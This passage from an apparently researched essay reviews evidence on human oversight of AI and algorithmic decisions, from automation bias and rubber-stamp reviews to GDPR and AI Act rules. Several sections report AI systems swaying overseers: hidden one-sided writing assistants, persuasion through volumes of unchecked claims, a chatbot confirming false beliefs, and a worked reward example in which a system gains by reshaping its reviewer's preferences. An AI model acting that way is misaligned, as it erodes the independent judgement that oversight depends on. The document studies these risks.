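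The tool marked the riskiest reports as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. They still investigated only 66% of these reports, and only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. The difference was larger where the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers' concern was justified.

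De-Arteaga and colleagues correctly conclude that workers successfully overrode erroneous scores, but the workers may not have known that the scores were wrong. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves, and someone who judges a report on that information will investigate more of the serious cases whatever the score. The workers protected some families from the effects of the erroneous scores, apparently without discovering the fault that produced them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score.

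The tool did influence the workers. For the reports that should have been marked mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Workers also corrected overestimates much less than underestimates, except among the highest scores. This may reflect a preference for caution, since a needless visit to a family seems less serious than a missed case of abuse. Overestimates and underestimates here are relative to the score the algorithm would have given with the right inputs, and that score could itself have been a poor guide to the child's situation.

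### Hiring and lending

In hiring, people often disagree about who the right candidate was, so it is hard to prove that an overseer followed a system too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias in such cases. Researchers can still measure whether overseers increase or reduce inequality in the outcomes.

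Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, did this at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can look through them or skip them, and then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and calculated

ratio = P(contacted | woman) / P(contacted | man)

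for the CVs available each month. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The system alone, if recruiters had contacted its top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination produces the fairest lists. The difference between the last two rows is weak evidence for this, because recruiters chose when to skip the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they skipped them more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, for example, the ratio for those vacancies would be lower whatever method they used.

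The evidence that recruiters changed the system's output is stronger, because the system's recommendations and the recruiters' choices can be compared on the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been trying to diversify their lists, consciously or not. Doing so deliberately would have been difficult, because the site hides candidates' names, photos and gender. Recruiters may instead have given more weight to qualifications that women on the list were more likely to have. The system may have learned its bias from recruiters' earlier decisions, when they could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters were partly correcting a pattern that they or their colleagues had created.

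Overseers can also add bias to a system that is less biased than they are. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants whether relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

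Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The Commission's own summaries seem to differ because each emphasizes a different one of these findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either kind of AI.

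The advice still affected the results. On average, participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, as Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

Before making any choices, participants said what kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. This is unusually direct evidence that overseers' preferences influence outcomes, though not always for the better, as when a racist oversaw university admissions.

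At work, overseers may act on their employer's preferences instead of their own. Thirteen of the professionals said in later interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment could not test this because its participants had no employer to please. They also had little at stake. They earned a few euros, depending on how well a chosen applicant had added numbers or how much money the applicant had returned in a game.

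### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Judges and recruiters ignore much algorithmic advice, despite the common worry about automation bias, and the type of task may explain why. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists and people could in principle find it. Distrust of algorithms appears more in predictions about what someone will do, which are bound to be wrong some of the time.

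In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
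|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists could see the image, so they had the evidence they needed to reject a wrong suggestion. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but helped a lot when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group, which had only five members, got more than half of those cases wrong. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be with a good system, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to errors but not how many errors would reach patients.

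Errors in a language model's advice can mislead doctors in a similar way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the average score on each by about 23 percentage points. The errors evidently misled doctors even though all of them had completed training in the use of AI.

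Doctors don't accept everything a language model proposes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors' influence seems to have reduced accuracy, although they may have used the model less skilfully than the researchers who tested it alone.

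Doctors do not always rely too much on algorithms when making diagnoses. Whether their reliance is harmful depends on how often the system is wrong and whether they can recognise when it is.

### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

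| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, AI improved people's performance, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The benefits reviewers fit this pattern. Their errors halved when they saw the system's proposals, but they still made more errors than the system did alone.

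Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at knowing when to rely on it. The child protection trial fits this pattern, and Grimon and Mills note that the workers had information the algorithm lacked. In the hiring and lending experiment, by contrast, most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The Dane County judge is a partial exception, since the judge was better than the algorithm but gained nothing from seeing its recommendation.

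The meta-analysis also found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between given options, and better results where they created something, such as a text. Reviewing an AI system's proposal is usually a choice between given options. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so they used weaker systems than today's. If today's systems outperform people on more tasks, −0.54 may be the more relevant figure for many reviewers.

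This is a reason not to rely on routine review to raise average accuracy. But as in the off-switch example, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops a few very harmful decisions.

### Reviews that last seconds

In all of these experiments, the overseers had time to look at the case. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. Software checked the treatment on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor to sign off. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors signed off the denials in batches of 50.

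Cigna said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the process speeds up payment for routine screenings, that reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that the software only matches codes and isn't AI. These replies are relevant to how much harm the process did and what to call it, but they don't explain how a doctor could judge a claim on medical grounds in about a second. If the reported times are right, the doctors' signatures didn't change the outcome of individual claims, because the software had already determined which ones they would deny. Someone at Cigna still influenced the outcomes by choosing which diagnoses went on the list.

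In 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

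The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers described what they did and the army mostly described what its rules require. Outsiders have no records they could use to check either account.

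A reviewer who checked only the target's sex, as the officer described, could have some influence by rejecting a woman whom the system had marked by mistake. But he could not detect that the system had marked the wrong man. If 10% of the men on the list were there by mistake, his check would remove none of them. He could still get a perfect hit rate on a test that planted only women's names among the targets.

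### Whether requiring oversight makes matters worse

A person's approval can also make a bad system easier to defend. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. Green also argues that the policies make algorithms look safe, so governments can adopt flawed systems that the public might otherwise reject. When such a system does harm, the blame can fall on the caseworker using it, while the officials who bought it and the company that built it escape responsibility.

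Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the debate focuses too much on the professional. A system can shape what a judge or caseworker notices and how confident she feels, even when she formally makes the final decision. But Ji considers it just as important that the person affected can understand, question and help change the decision. A judge's careful review does little for a defendant who can't find out that a mistaken record raised his score.

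The main reply to Green is that people often know things the system doesn't. Researchers at the Berlin internet institute HIIG argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. The child protection studies support this reply with evidence about outcomes. The workers in Allegheny County had heard the call and could read the records, and they investigated many families that looked safe because the score was faulty. Under full automation, the faulty score would have decided those cases.

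This evidence shows that human oversight can work, but it doesn't justify requiring it everywhere. A reviewer who has only the algorithm's inputs adds no information, and neither does a doctor who signs 50 denials at once. The second fault Green finds in oversight policies also remains even if some overseers are good. Both the Allegheny worker and the Cigna doctor satisfy a policy that requires only a human reviewer, so an agency can cite either of them as a safeguard.

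Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. Critics who are more optimistic about overseers can accept this, since good overseers should pass. But an agency that tested experienced workers would have to repeat the test once most of its staff had never worked without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to assess families before the county introduced the score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

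## Does the system shape the overseer's preference first?

A caseworker who starts after her county adopts a risk-scoring tool learns partly from its scores what a dangerous family looks like. Years later, she may read every report carefully, judge the same facts consistently, and overrule the tool when she disagrees with it. Her preference is firm, and it determines which families get a visit. But if she took her idea of danger from the tool, her agreement with it is weak evidence that the tool is right.

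Baum and Laux distinguish judgement formed beside a system from judgement formed through it. A judge who considers a risk score along with the law and her own impression of the defendant forms her judgement beside the system. As an example of judgement formed through a system, they describe a clinician who oversees software that warns of danger in an intensive care unit. She can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds, but after long use she has learned to see risk through its models, and she still does so when she overrides them. Baum and Laux call her position precarious because effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system. Asking for her view before she sees an alert would not restore that independence, since the system has already influenced how she forms the view.

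Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. The clinician fails it to some degree, because her judgement draws on patterns she would not know without the software. But a system can also steer someone towards an opinion they could have reached without it. The test would miss this influence, which experiments on writing assistants have found.

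### Opinions that shift while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

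People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing and the effect was largest among those who finished fastest. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and people who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side.

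Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted average opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted it the other way by 0.19. These effects are small. Assuming opinions follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who had used the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person who had written alone about 56% of the time.

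Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, so a gradual build-up of good arguments probably doesn't explain the shift. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without a settled opinion may infer one from what they have just written. Such a preference would be constructed partly from the assistant's suggestions.

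*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, and most participants were unaware of it. The subjects included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect isn't limited to questions on which people have no strong views. The news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions moved opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, and warning people about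 the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result. They also made the assistants deliberately one-sided, which most office software is not.

A reviewer who edits an AI system's draft reasons for refusing a claim is in a similar position to these writers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested something closer to the routine of checking proposals. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw the answer of an AI with a known bias, and could then change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Working with the AI for 300 rounds also made people more biased. They had answered before seeing the AI's answer in every round,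 so an overseer's first answers may become less independent over time even if she always gives them before seeing the system's.

### Persuasion in conversation

An overseer who doubts a proposal may ask the system to defend it, and current systems are very good at doing so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

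The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

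Much of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

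This is a problem for any overseer who relies on a system's explanation to decide whether to approve its output. She may become confident in her judgement because the explanation contained many claims, whether or not they were true. But the people in these experiments didn't know the subject in detail and had no duty to check anything. A reviewer with the file open can look up a claim if she has time. The AI systems were also told to persuade, which a system that drafts benefit decisions normally wouldn't be.

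The effect mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A view that fades this much would often fail a test of whether the person repeats her judgement months later. However, participants averaged only about four conversations each, typically lasting around 14 minutes, whereas an overseer may consult the same system every day for years.

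A changed preference can have consequences before it fades. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but people had already made the original donations. Likewise, a reviewer who is only briefly persuaded can approve a decision that lasts for years.

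### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025, to see how often AI systems might distort people's judgement outside experiments. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. They define values as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Asking for advice does not by itself count as disempowerment, since people can defer to an adviser and still act on their own values.

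A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or made up information, or users systematically left moral judgements or many of their decisions to Claude. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), but that would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

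Another Claude model did the classifying. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

In a separate collection of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, so they can't say how the same user would have rated a less accommodating reply.

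They also did not ask users again later. The nearest evidence comes from people who returned to a conversation after acting on it. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values got fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, and most of those users continued to hold the beliefs.

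Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the December sample in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but they could have recognised one only if the user had noticed the distortion and said so. Their method would therefore miss a user who had fully adopted the system's values, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

Ratings like these can also influence the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random. So it neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

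### Losing the skill to disagree

A system can also weaken an overseer's judgement without giving her any opinion, by doing the work that would have kept up her skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Not every lost skill matters in this way. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to act on her values. But a reviewer may need the lost skill to tell whether the system is wrong.

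The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs confirmation, because the study compared two periods without randomisation, and patients or working conditions may have changed between them.

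A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
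|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, with adjustment for patient differences where needed. For all the doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.95 times the odds before it was introduced, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.11. The decline in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is outside that range, but the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

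This is evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't show what happens over a career. Each Norwegian doctor used the AI for between 69 and 312 procedures, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing it. The doctors had also learned to do colonoscopies without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied trainees instead, and found that those taught with AI later did better on quality measures than those taught conventionally. That study included only six doctors, so individual talent could account for the difference.

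*The oversight paradox* goes too far when it suggests that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the work without AI, because the evidence is divided even in colonoscopy, the field with the most direct measurements. Colonoscopy may also preserve skill better than other work does, since the doctor still handles the instrument and watches the screen throughout, while a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts loses more of the practice.

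### When a system can change the preference it has to satisfy

If an AI system influences what its overseer wants, designers who tell it to satisfy her preferences have to specify which preferences they mean. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, formalizes this problem.

A standard model of an AI agent gives it a reward, R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The function R stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently cares about. It can change over time, and the agent's actions can change it. The same action with the same result can then be worth different amounts:

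R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the system in the benefits office writes letters explaining refusals, and the reviewer prefers detailed letters. If it writes detailed letters, her preference stays the same. If it writes short ones, she gets used to them and after three months prefers them. She would rate a month of letters as follows, out of 10:

| | By her earlier preferences | By her later preferences |
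|---|---|---|
| **Detailed letters** | 6 | 3 |
| **Short letters** | 2 | 9 |

The system should write detailed letters if it has to satisfy the preferences she started with, but short ones if it has to satisfy the preferences she would have after getting used to short letters.

It might seem fairer to go by whatever she prefers at the time. Over a year, detailed letters would score 12 × 6 = 72. Short letters would score 2 for three months and 9 for the other nine, or 6 + 81 = 87. The system would therefore do best to write letters she dislikes until her taste changes. It needs no intention to manipulate her, because a higher total is all it is after. (The sum also assumes that a 9 from the later reviewer means as much as a 9 from the earlier one, which is hard to justify.)

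Asking the reviewer at the end of the year doesn't help either, because the letters she has received will have shaped her preference. Whether they were detailed or short, she will say they were the right choice.

A cautious designer might let the system depart from the office's existing practice only if the reviewer's earlier and later preferences both favour the change. This would prevent the manipulation, but it would also rule out changes for the better. The reviewer may have come to like short letters because claimants understood them, and holding her to her earlier preference would then ignore what she had learned.

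Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and concluded that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing training methods can give systems an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. The mathematics can represent a change in preferences, but someone still has to decide which changes count as learning and which as manipulation.

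### Which influences leave a preference one's own

A preference can still be the overseer's own when the system has helped to cause it, because all preferences have causes. A radiologist learned what a tumour looks like from teachers, textbooks and older colleagues, and her diagnoses are still her own. If outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, no overseer would have preferences of their own. Anyone who objects that the system shaped the overseer's preference therefore has to object to particular kinds of influence.

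The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked at how a desire fits with the rest of what a person wants. An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that desire, so if she takes the drug, she is moved by a desire she does not identify with. On this view, the reviewer's liking for short letters is her own if, on reflection, she wants to be guided by it. Sharma and colleagues' idea of authenticity similarly compares a judgement with something deeper in the same person. This comparison works well for the users who wrote "it wasn't me" but badly for thorough influence, because a system that changes what someone wants may also change what she thinks of wanting it, and the reviewer who has come to prefer short letters would pass the test.

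Jon Elster, a social theorist, asked instead how the preference arose. In the fable that gave his book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences like this adaptive, meaning that people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. Overseers face the same pressure. A reviewer whose manager reinstates every decision she rejects may stop wanting to reject any, and one with 200 files a day may come to feel that a glance at each is enough. An organisation can check for this by giving reviewers more time or authority and seeing whether their old standards return. But this test is of little use for Jakesch's participants, who were already free to write whatever they liked.

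A third test asks whether the person would accept the influence if she knew about it. The philosopher John Christman defended a version of this, in which a desire is someone's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. The tests give different answers in cases like these:

| How the view arose | Does she endorse it on reflection? | Did she adapt to limited options? | Would she accept the influence once told? |
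|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant suggested text for only one side | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Her manager reversed every rejection, so she stopped wanting to reject | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| A chatbot persuaded her with false claims | Only until she finds out | No | No |
| Alerts taught her a warning sign that later tests confirmed | Yes | No | Yes |

The third test fits oversight best because it separates the last case from the others. Under this test, learning from a system does not automatically discredit a clinician's preference. The test also explains why one-sided suggestions are wrong even when they lead to a reasonable opinion, since their effect depended on people not noticing that they were one-sided.

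It can be hard to tell whether people accept a system's influence on their preferences. People's opinions still shifted after researchers warned them that the writing assistant was biased. They may have thought about the influence and accepted it, or objected to it but been unable to undo it. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the influence as well as the opinion. The answer may also depend on how things turned out. Users who disowned messages Claude had written often did so after a bad reception, and some might have called the same words their own if the reply had been warm. An organisation that wants an honest answer should therefore ask before the overseer knows whether her decision worked out.

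All three tests also concern one person at a time, but the experiments can only show influence across a group. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good for society by ten percentage points. Many of those people would have said so anyway, and the data can't show which ones. Similarly, an office that compared reviewers who use its system with reviewers who don't might learn that the system had shifted its users' standards, but not which of their approvals to discount.

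## When does the law treat human involvement as real?

Experiments on groups of overseers rarely show which of their approvals the system changed, but courts have to rule on single decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a benefit, a loan or a job can count. Because of the word "solely", courts have to ask whether a human really took part in the decision.

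European data protection authorities interpret this right as a general ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, it needs safeguards, such as letting the person contest the outcome before a human.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who has no influence on the decision. Suppose a benefits office employs someone to click "approve" on every refusal its software proposes. On a literal reading, Article 22 would no longer apply, because a human took part. The claimant would lose the safeguards for automated decisions even though the reviewer never opened her file.

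### Authority, competence and the relevant data

The authorities therefore require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, they still treat the decision as solely automated.

A reviewer needs authority to influence a decision, and she needs competence and attention to the data to form her own judgement. She can meet some of these conditions and still contribute nothing. The Cigna doctors were presumably competent to assess a claim, but they can't have considered much data in 1.2 seconds. The words "actual influence" go further because they concern the reviewer's effect on the result, not just her ability to affect it. The authorities don't explain how to measure that effect.

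### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

A company can also argue that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score, SCHUFA said that it had only supplied information and that the bank had decided. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low.

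The Court wanted to prevent a gap in people's protection. The bank could say that its own staff had decided, and it couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would say that it had decided nothing. Baum and Laux note that whether a score legally counts as a decision is a separate question of interpretation, and that analyzing who caused what can help frame that question but not settle it.

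Of the European rules, this one comes closest to testing for counterfactual influence, since it depends on how far the lender's decision follows the score. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement alone would be weak evidence that the score influenced decisions. The Dane County judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations he or she never saw. Suppose that a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90% of the same applicants without seeing the score, the score may have changed few decisions. If they would have refused 40%, it changed at least 55 in every 100. A bank could estimate the refusal rate without the score by hiding it from loan officers in a random sample of applications.

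### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review at Uber was more than a formality. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and said its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

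Uber lost because it could not support its claim with evidence. The drivers did not have to prove that nobody had read their files, which would have been nearly impossible because Uber held the records.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a larger case. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority thus found no review at all, whereas the 2023 ruling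 concerned a review that Uber could not show to be real.

Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. According to the Greek news report *Ολλανδία*, from Newsbeast, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says its policies include human review. Such a policy is relevant, but it doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular driver's case.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

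The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the design of the system. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems must build them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
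- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and access to benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Until then, an applicant rejected by a recruitment tool has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on employment and discrimination law.

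The duty concerning automation bias is unusual in addressing how overseers form their judgements. But it requires only that they can remain aware of the bias, which may not be enough. Errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled doctors who had completed AI training, and warning people that a writing assistant was one-sided did not stop their opinions from shifting. A provider could put a notice on the screen and an employer could add a training session without either having to measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

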